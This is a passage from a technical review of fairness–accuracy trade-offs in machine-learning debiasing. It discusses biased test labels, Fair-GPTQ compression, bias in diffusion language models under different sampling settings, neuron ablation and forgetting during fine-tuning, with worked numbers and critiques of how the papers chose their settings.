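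The most recent test found little connection between stereotypes and decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight models Chilean surnames that signal an elite or an ordinary background. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 points more probability on high-status schooling for elite surnames than for ordinary ones, but it scored otherwise identical applicants almost equally. Llama 4 Maverick showed a gap of only 7 points in its guesses, but it was the only model to give elite surnames a statistically detectable scoring advantage, a small one of about 0.1 standard deviations. Across models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the scoring advantage was 0.20, but eight models are too few to rule out a much stronger correlation.

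A curve that measures fairness with a stereotype test is therefore evidence about stereotyping, but only weak evidence about how equally an application will treat people. A-INLP's curve on StereoSet is relevant to someone who publishes text written by GPT-2. An employer who builds a CV classifier on the same model needs a second curve that measures fairness by the classifier's own gaps, and the best method or setting may be different there.

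### Testing on labels without the added bias

Biased test labels can mislead even when the fairness axis measures the right gap. Suppose 60 students deserve to pass in each of two groups of 100, but examiners wrongly fail 20 of the deserving students in the second group. One model copies the examiners' decisions exactly, and another predicts what each student deserves.

| Measure | Copies the examiners | Predicts what students deserve |
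|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on deserved labels | 90% | 100% |
| Difference in pass rates | 20 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap, recorded labels | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap, deserved labels | 33 points | 0 |

On the recorded labels, switching to the second model lowers accuracy by ten points and removes a 20-point difference in pass rates, which looks like a typical trade-off. On the deserved labels, the same switch improves both. The equal opportunity gap does not show the problem at all on the recorded labels, because the 20 students who deserved to pass but were recorded as failing don't count as true passes. Equalized odds would even penalise the better model for passing them.

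Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, tested this effect by adding known biases to real data. They started from student records in which men and women had similar pass rates, and assumed those records were correct. Two datasets cover Open University students, 7,040 on a science and technology course and 7,632 on a social science course. A third, with 532 students on a Portuguese course, has exactly equal pass rates because the researchers removed some of the girls who had passed.

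To imitate biased marking, they lowered the scores of one group, in this case boys or men:

$$S_b = S - \beta A c + N$$

$S$ is the original score, $A$ is 1 for the penalised group and 0 for the other, $c$ is half the range of scores, and $N$ is random noise. The setting $\beta$ controls the strength of the bias. If scores run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, a $\beta$ of 0.3 takes three marks off every boy, so a boy who scored 12 fails unless the noise raises his score enough to pass.

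They also imitated biased selection by removing people from the data. One version removed members of the penalised group at random, and another removed mostly low scorers from that group. A third, "malicious selection", removed successful members of the penalised group and unsuccessful members of the other. They trained models on data with increasing amounts of each bias, applied eight debiasing methods, and tested the results on both the original and the biased test data.

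The original and biased test data often led to opposite conclusions. With biased marking on the science course, two forms of reject option classification did best on the original labels but poorly on the biased ones, in both accuracy and fairness. Three other methods, including one that only removed gender from the model's input, did well on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. With malicious selection, reweighting the training examples improved both accuracy and fairness on the original test data, but on the biased test data accuracy was lower and the difference in pass rates did not improve.

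Several methods improved accuracy and fairness together, so Legast and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off when the test data is free of bias. This fits the MOJI results, where moderate debiasing improved both measures on a balanced test set.

Debiasing can still lower accuracy. When a method that randomly changes predictions to equalise error rates narrowed the gaps, it usually lowered accuracy, even on the original labels. Some methods made the results worse when the penalised group's low scorers were missing. Without them, the group looks stronger than it is, and a method that only changes decisions in its favour adds to the error.

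The result also depends on the starting data. The groups had nearly equal pass rates, so a model could be accurate and still pass both groups equally often. If the true rates differ, enforcing equal pass rates lowers accuracy even when every label is correct. Legast and colleagues left the full Portuguese dataset out of their comparison of methods because its pass rates differed by 5.7 points between groups, which violated their assumption of nearly equal rates. Even when pass rates are equal, individual students can receive the wrong mark.

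The experiment shows that biased test data can create an apparent trade-off and change which method looks best. It doesn't show how much of the performance loss measured on BIOS or GPT-2 comes from biased test data. The data was tabular, most results appear only as graphs, and the eight methods included none that change the training objective, such as adversarial training. Label bias is probably a minor problem on BIOS, since the professions come from the biographies themselves, but people with biographies online may not be typical of their profession. It is more serious for COMPAS, where the labels depend on who gets arrested again. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy against recorded labels when they found that debiasing often lowers it.

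### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that calling the trade-off inherent hides assumptions about what ought to count as fair or accurate. These include the assumptions that accuracy and fairness oppose each other by nature, that mathematical equality between groups is an adequate model of fairness, and that one can measure both accuracy and fairness without considering the history behind the data.

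They argue that if the labels contain past discrimination, the trade-off is close to a tautology, because accuracy means agreeing with the labels and fairness requires disagreeing with some of them. Researchers usually call the result a "cost of fairness", but one could equally call it a "cost of accuracy". In the marking example, agreeing perfectly with the examiners means failing 20 students who deserve to pass.

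In practice, people who deploy models often have no other labels. A bank will judge a credit model by recorded defaults, and it may never use a model that does ten points worse on them. Arzaghi and colleagues chose their models by accuracy and then measured fairness, because they expect deployers to put predictive performance first. For anyone in that position, the measured loss in performance is real and it makes sense to plot it.

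Both sides can be right, because the plotted loss of accuracy measures disagreement with the recorded labels. Whether the decisions also get worse depends on which labels are wrong, and for whom. The difference matters most when someone uses a rule to select a model. In the marking example, the better model loses ten points of accuracy on the recorded labels, so a rule that allows a loss of at most five would reject it and keep the model that copies the examiners.

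Calling the trade-off inherent is therefore too strong as a general claim, but dismissing a measured drop in performance requires evidence that the labels are wrong. Checking a sample of labels can provide that evidence. If the examiners in the marking example had graded thousands of students in the same way, new examiners could re-mark 400 randomly chosen papers without knowing whose they were. An accuracy of around 90% on those papers would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, small enough to show that the model that copies the original examiners is worse. Some labels can't be checked this way. For example, nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. In such cases, researchers can assume different rates of wrong labels for each group and check whether the ranking of methods changes.

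## Debiasing large language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models are used for many tasks, so measuring their performance requires several benchmarks, and each version of a model takes far more compute to train and test than a BIOS classifier. This makes it harder to trace a trade-off curve, and recent papers tend to report a few points instead.

### A bias term inside compression

Developers often compress a model before they run it by rounding its weights to a small set of values, at most 16 with 4 bits per weight. This rounding, called quantization, saves memory and time but can also make the model more biased. *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025) re-plots earlier results in which compressing LLaMA-13B raised the share of biased answers to questions about Sikhs by 14.2 points.

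Their method modifies GPTQ, a common way of choosing the rounded weights. GPTQ runs sample text through each layer and keeps the layer's output close to the original. Fair-GPTQ uses pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one with its anti-stereotype, and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{W'}\; \|WX_0 - W'X_0\|^2 + \|WX_1 - W'X_1\|^2 + \alpha\,\|W'(X_0 - X_1)\|^2$$

$W$ and $W'$ are the layer's original and compressed weights, and $X_0$ and $X_1$ are its inputs for the two sentences. The first two terms keep the outputs accurate. The third penalises differences between the layer's outputs for the two sentences, and its coefficient $\alpha$ is the trade-off hyperparameter. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary GPTQ.

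In an invented layer with two weights, the first input is 2 in both sentences, and the second is 1 in the stereotyped sentence and −1 in the other. Before rounding, the best solution keeps the first weight unchanged and divides the second by $1+2\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 shrinks the second weight by 17%, and 0.5 halves it. The algorithm then rounds the weights column by column, adjusting those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. The penalty applies to any difference between the paired sentences, whether or not it is a stereotype, so a large $\alpha$ probably removes useful information too.

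### Why 0.1, when 0.25 scores better

Proskurina and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They measured performance on HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of a text, and fairness on UnQover. UnQover asks questions about social groups without giving enough information to answer them. The correct answer is always "unknown", so higher accuracy means less reliance on stereotypes. The table omits $\alpha = 0.05$, whose results appear only in a graph. The last two DTO scores are calculated from the accuracies.

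| α | HellaSwag | UnQover | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GPTQ) | 62.27 | 33.30 | 0.542 |
| 0.1 | 60.57 | 58.89 | 0.403 |
| 0.25 | 59.68 | 75.46 | 0.334 |
| 0.5 | 54.80 | 39.54 | 0.534 |

(The DTO here is the usual distance to (1, 1) divided by √2, so that the worst possible score is 1.)

Proskurina and colleagues favour small values such as 0.1 because they reduce bias a lot while largely preserving performance, but 0.25 is clearly better by DTO. Going from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the HellaSwag score by 0.9 points and raises the UnQover score by 16.6. The 0.1 model even falls slightly below the straight line between the GPTQ model and the 0.25 model. Sending about two thirds of the questions to the 0.25 model and the rest to the GPTQ model would match the 0.1 model's HellaSwag accuracy and give about 61% on UnQover, although keeping two models in memory would defeat the purpose of compression.

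0.1 is still a defensible default. Proskurina and colleagues used it for all six models in their main comparison. They tried larger values on only one instruction-tuned model, and both scores collapsed somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5, so it is unknown where the collapse begins for other models. Arrows in the table run from GPTQ to Fair-GPTQ.

| Model | HellaSwag | UnQover | DTO, uncompressed | DTO, GPTQ | DTO, Fair-GPTQ |
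|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.3 → 58.7 | 27.6 → 26.7 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.607 |
| OPT-6.7B | 49.8 → 46.4 | 32.1 → 36.3 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.589 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 56.4 → 53.9 | 70.1 → 77.8 | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.3 → 57.0 | 14.0 → 26.7 | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.601 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.3 → 60.6 | 33.3 → 58.9 | 0.526 | 0.542 | 0.403 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.6 → 55.5 | 71.7 → 73.6 | 0.358 | 0.367 | 0.366 |

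Fair-GPTQ has a better DTO than GPTQ on five of the six models, though by only 0.001 on Qwen-2.5. It has a better DTO than the uncompressed model on only two, Qwen-3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The same $\alpha$ raised UnQover accuracy by 25.6 points on Mistral-7B-Instruct and lowered it by 0.9 on Mistral-7B, a model of the same size without instruction training. The result also depends on the fairness measure. On Qwen-3, UnQover accuracy improved, but the score on a test of whether the model associates occupations with male or female words moved further from its ideal of 50, from 88.6 to 90.9.

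Proskurina and colleagues want users to validate $\alpha$ in the setting where they will use the model, because the bias there depends on what people ask, which groups are involved and how bias is measured. This takes fairly little compute, since a new $\alpha$ requires no retraining. They swept $\alpha$ on HellaSwag and UnQover, the same benchmarks they used for their headline DTO scores, and describe no separate questions for choosing $\alpha$.

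The sentence pairs also need validating. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 58.9% on UnQover with pairs from StereoSet, but only 43.5% with pairs from CrowS-Pairs. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did better with CrowS-Pairs (79.2%) than with StereoSet (73.6%). When Proskurina and colleagues compressed the Mistral model five times, with CrowS-Pairs and a different 90% of StereoSet each time, the standard deviation was 0.8 points. Those runs all used the same mixture of sources, so they don't show how much another source would change the result. CrowS-Pairs is also no longer a fair test once its sentences have guided the compression.

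The main version of Fair-GPTQ has two different reported CrowS-Pairs scores on the small model OPT-1.3B, 59.57 and 62.91, compared with 65.47 for GPTQ. This discrepancy affects the choice of which weights to debias. If 62.91 is right, applying the penalty to only one type of weight matrix gives practically the same fairness (62.95) with lower perplexity (16.05 instead of 16.51).

### Three ways to pick alpha

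Compression is also about speed, so Proskurina and colleagues add it to the DTO as a third dimension. They call the result the Three-Target Optimum, or TTO. Their published scores match this formula:

$$\text{TTO} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\text{Perf})^2 + (1-\text{Fair})^2 + (1-\text{Eff})^2}{3}}$$

The efficiency score (Eff) is based on the time a model takes to produce a token (TTO). The fastest model in the comparison, at 4.12 milliseconds, scores 1, and the slowest, at 10.84 milliseconds, scores 0.

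On this scale, the gap between the fastest and slowest models counts as much as the gap between 0% and 100% accuracy. Compressing Llama-3.1 with plain GPTQ cut its UnQover accuracy from 30.1% to 14.0%, yet its TTO improved from 0.739 to 0.560. Speed does not affect the choice of $\alpha$, because GPTQ and Fair-GPTQ models run equally fast, so TTO ranks the settings in the same order as DTO.

Proskurina and colleagues list three ways to select $\alpha$: maximise performance, minimise bias under a performance constraint, or optimise a joint objective such as TTO. Among the four settings in the first table, maximising performance would select an $\alpha$ of 0, which means no debiasing. Under a constraint, a user who can accept a loss of two points on HellaSwag would choose 0.1, and one who can accept a loss of three would choose 0.25. Optimising TTO would also select 0.25, which has a better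 (lower) score than 0.1, at 0.275 against 0.331. The preference for 0.1 therefore fits a constraint with a limit between 1.7 and 2.6 points better than it fits the joint objective.

Selecting models only for maximum fairness would be risky here too. In a check on OPT-1.3B, Proskurina and colleagues paired sentences at random, and one of the resulting models scored 47.88 on CrowS-Pairs, very close to the ideal of 50, but had a perplexity above 15,000.

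### Diffusion models and two bias scores

Most language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a window of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, not necessarily from left to right. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in three diffusion language models: LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B.

Whoever runs such a model chooses how many tokens it fills per step, how long a block it completes before moving on, and which blanks it fills first. Saito and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens per step, blocks of 8, 32 and 128 positions, and two rules for the order, which makes 24 sampling configurations. Two of these are equivalent, because the order doesn't matter when the model fills a whole block of eight in one step.

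The questions come from Open-BBQ. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi on Uber, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. Half of the 10,000 test questions are ambiguous like this one, and the correct answer is that one can't tell. The other half, the disambiguated questions, contain the information needed to choose. Let $n_{\text{bias}}$ be the number of answers that follow the stereotype, $n_{\text{anti}}$ the number that name the other person, and $n_{\text{none}}$ the number that name neither. The two bias scores are

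$$s_{\text{dis}} = \frac{n_{\text{bias}}-n_{\text{anti}}}{n_{\text{bias}}+n_{\text{anti}}}, \qquad s_{\text{amb}} = \frac{n_{\text{bias}}-n_{\text{anti}}}{n_{\text{bias}}+n_{\text{anti}}+n_{\text{none}}}$$

Both scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no leaning. On ambiguous questions, the original LLaDA-8B answered "can't tell" 70.3% of the time and had a bias score of 0.123, so it must have followed the stereotype in about 21.0% of answers and gone against it in 8.7%. If the formula excluded the "can't tell" answers, as the one for disambiguated questions does, the score would be 0.41. All three models score close to 0 on disambiguated questions, so the results below are for ambiguous ones.

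A model that always answered "can't tell" would get a bias score of 0 on the ambiguous questions, so that score needs a check like the minimum accuracy on BIOS. Accuracy on the disambiguated questions can be that check, because "can't tell" is always wrong for them.

### Two kinds of training and their costs

Saito and colleagues debiased each model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer another 10,000 Open-BBQ questions correctly. In self-distillation (dOPSD), the model writes whole answers, then learns to match early in the writing what the original model predicts when more of the text is in place. They can add a fairness term to either method to push the model to give contrasting group words, such as "man" and "woman", equal probability. The weight on this term, $\lambda$, is a trade-off hyperparameter.

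They then tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU). They counted a change as significant if its 95% bootstrap interval, from 5,000 resamples of the test items, excluded zero. The table shows some of the results at or near the default sampling settings. "JS" is the version of the fairness term that gave the lowest average bias, and † marks a significant loss.

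| Model | Ambiguous bias | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.123 | 75.4 | 61.9 | 52.2 |
| with SFT | 0.015 | 75.1 | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| with SFT + JS | 0.000 | 75.6 | 62.8 | 57.6 |
| with dOPSD | 0.064 | 71.8† | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| with dOPSD + JS | 0.011 | 70.8† | 60.4 | 54.8 |
| Dream-7B | 0.090 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| with SFT | 0.002 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| with SFT + JS | 0.000 | 78.5 | 63.1† | 68.2 |
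| with dOPSD | 0.089 | 66.2† | 64.8† | 68.3 |
| with dOPSD + JS | 0.015 | 68.6† | 63.4† | 67.1† |

Saito and colleagues' summary that debiasing works without degrading downstream performance holds for plain SFT but not for dOPSD. Plain SFT caused no significant loss on any benchmark for any of the three models. All 12 dOPSD models, with and without a fairness term, lost significantly on GSM8K, by 3 to 8 points. Chance can't explain all 12 losses, because only three or four of the 72 tests (24 trained models on three benchmarks) would come out significant by chance.

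At these settings, plain SFT is better than plain dOPSD on every measure in the table, and one training run on LLaDA-8B takes five minutes instead of 16 hours. SFT's bias is near zero partly because its training and test questions come from the same benchmark. Its lead might be smaller on a different test of bias.

### One model as a cloud of points

All of those scores could change with the sampling configuration. With blocks of 128, one token per step and the rule that fills in the most certain blanks first, the original Dream-7B is the least biased of the three models, scoring 0.089 against 0.121 for LLaDA-8B and 0.130 for LLaDA-1.5. With the other rule, it is the most biased, scoring 0.187 against 0.122 for LLaDA-8B and 0.138 for LLaDA-1.5. The weights are the same both times, and nearly all the answers were usable.

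The ranking of debiasing methods changes too. The table gives the ambiguous bias of LLaDA-8B over the 24 configurations.

| Version | Default | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.122 | 0.095 | 0.153 |
| SFT | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.169 |
| dOPSD | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.118 |
| dOPSD + JS | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

SFT scores highest with a block size of eight and eight tokens per step, where it is more biased than the original model (0.169 against 0.130). It is less biased than dOPSD in every other configuration.

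A diffusion model with fixed weights therefore has several points on a plot of performance against fairness, one for each sampling configuration, and varying $\lambda$ moves all of them. Someone who always uses one configuration can ignore the rest and draw an ordinary curve. A company whose customers choose their own speed might judge each model by its highest bias over the configurations on offer. By that rule, dOPSD with the JS term is much better than plain SFT, but it loses 4.6 points on GSM8K. SFT with the JS term avoids that loss, and its bias stays within about 0.04 of zero in nearly all configurations of LLaDA-8B. But its bias reaches 0.103 on LLaDA-1.5, so this method also needs to be checked on each model.

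Saito and colleagues ran GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU at only one configuration each, so performance at the other configurations is unknown. The only quality measure they report for every configuration is how often a model fails to give its final answer in the required format. They exclude these failures from the bias score, which can make the score meaningless when few answers remain. In the fastest configuration, 99.6% of Dream's answers failed, and the remaining 40 or so gave a bias score of exactly 0. After dOPSD, about ten usable answers remained, and they gave the worst possible score, 1.

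### Switching off neurons

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, debias a model without retraining it or changing the prompt. They look for words, such as "gentle", from which the model predicts a person's gender or other group with the most certainty. They then identify which neurons feeding the last layer contribute most to the bias, and fix a chosen share of them at a constant value. The forward version of the method has the model predict the group from the word, while the backward version starts from the group and compares the words the model predicts.

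On BBQ, the multiple-choice original of Open-BBQ, the backward version raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 74.5% but lowered its accuracy on disambiguated questions from 91.2% to 89.0%. A prompt asking the model to be fair gave 75.1% and 86.1%, and a prompt asking it to first explain which answers rest on invalid assumptions gave 87.7% and 73.0%. None of the three methods is more accurate than another on both kinds of question. The backward version ranks first when Lin and colleagues average the two accuracies, but a user whose questions are mostly ambiguous would prefer the last prompt.

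Lin and colleagues also test on StereoSet. Their published percentages fit test sets of 128 items for gender, 481 for nationality, 405 for profession and 79 for religion. Doubling the first three and adding the 79 gives 2,107, one more than the 2,106 fill-in items that Proskurina and colleagues count in StereoSet's development set. Lin and colleagues therefore seem to have tested on every religion item but only half of the items in the other three categories, leaving the other half for choosing settings. If so, they had no separate religion items for validation, and their religion scores may be too good.

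They are also very imprecise. The forward version raised Llama-3.1's ICAT on religion from 78.5 to 91.1, a large gain that comes from the model choosing just five more anti-stereotypes. Converting the scores back into counts gives 41 stereotypes, 31 anti-stereotypes and 7 meaningless fillers for the original model, and 38, 36 and 5 for the debiased one.

### Forgetting as a measure of damage

As Meade and colleagues warned, a model can score well on StereoSet only because training has damaged it. In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate this damage from a real reduction in bias by fine-tuning BERT on three sets of news text. The first contains gendered words, the second is the same text with those words swapped, and the third has no gendered words. They track the stereotype score, accuracy on a sentiment task after further training,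 and perplexity, which they use to measure how much the model has forgotten overall.

The swapped text brought the stereotype score to the ideal of 50, as intended. The text without gendered words also brought it to 50 and then tended to overshoot, although the model can learn nothing about gender from it. This text caused the most forgetting and the lowest sentiment accuracy. The swapped and unswapped texts caused about equal forgetting and gave similar accuracy, so swapping the words did no extra harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on overall forgetting, but they support this with graphs and report no correlation coefficient. The three texts also differed much less in their effects on Llama-3.2-1B.

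Fine-tuning on the neutral text could serve as a baseline, as random relabelling does in Fairea. A debiasing method that fine-tunes a model should at least beat the same amount of fine-tuning on text unrelated to the groups.

Two common remedies for forgetting didn't help. Adding more neutral text to the swapped text increased forgetting. A penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions made little difference to BERT and stopped Llama from becoming fair. Liu and colleagues write that the penalty resulted in a lower perplexity for Llama, presumably compared with fine-tuning without it. But perplexity still rose from 19 in the original model to 40 with the penalty, so the model had forgotten a lot.

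### What a full curve would cost

None of the four papers ranks methods by an area. The closest to a full curve is the sweep over five values of $\alpha$, for one model and one pair of benchmarks. Saito and colleagues compare a few values of $\lambda$, but only by bias and Open-BBQ accuracy. Their chosen settings have the same bias scores in this comparison as in the final results, which suggests that they chose $\lambda$ on the test questions. Liu and colleagues plot each measure against training time and don't describe choosing settings on held-out data. Lin and colleagues compare methods at one setting each. Only they seem to have set test items aside, at least for three of the four parts of StereoSet.

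Computing an area with several performance benchmarks requires a way to combine them. Averaging is simple but can hide a loss. SFT with the JS term lowers Dream's average over GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU by only 0.3 points, because a gain of 4.7 on GSM8K nearly cancels a loss of 4.8 on IFEval. Using the largest loss on any benchmark as the performance axis would show this loss and keep the plot two-dimensional.

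The alternative is to keep every benchmark as its own axis and measure a volume, as Fairical's hypervolume does. This requires a floor for each axis, below which a model's volume is zero, and the result depends heavily on the floors chosen. For one model, the volume is the product of its margins above the floors. With a floor of 60% on all three benchmarks and 0 for fairness, Dream with SFT and the JS term has 28% of the volume of Dream with plain SFT. Lowering the benchmark floors to 50% raises this to 63%. Two benchmarks that test nearly the same skill would also count that skill twice.

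The number of points is a bigger obstacle. On the eight-GPU machine that Saito and colleagues used, testing one trained model at the default speed takes about 2.6 hours for Open-BBQ and about the same for the other three benchmarks combined. If testing time is proportional to the number of steps, testing one model in all 24 configurations would take about 59 hours. Testing five values of $\lambda$ would take 295 hours, and training would add 80 hours for dOPSD or less than half an hour for SFT. The total is roughly two weeks for one debiasing method on one model with a single random seed.

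The user can avoid most of this by fixing the sampling configuration first, which cuts the testing for five values of $\lambda$ to about 26 hours. A first pass could also use fewer questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error of LLaDA-8B's bias score is about 0.008 with 5,000 ambiguous questions and about 0.024 with 500. The smaller sample is enough to discard a setting that leaves the bias near 0.12, but not to choose between settings that score 0.015 and 0.03. That choice requires the full set of questions and ideally a second training run, since Saito and colleagues trained each of their models only once.
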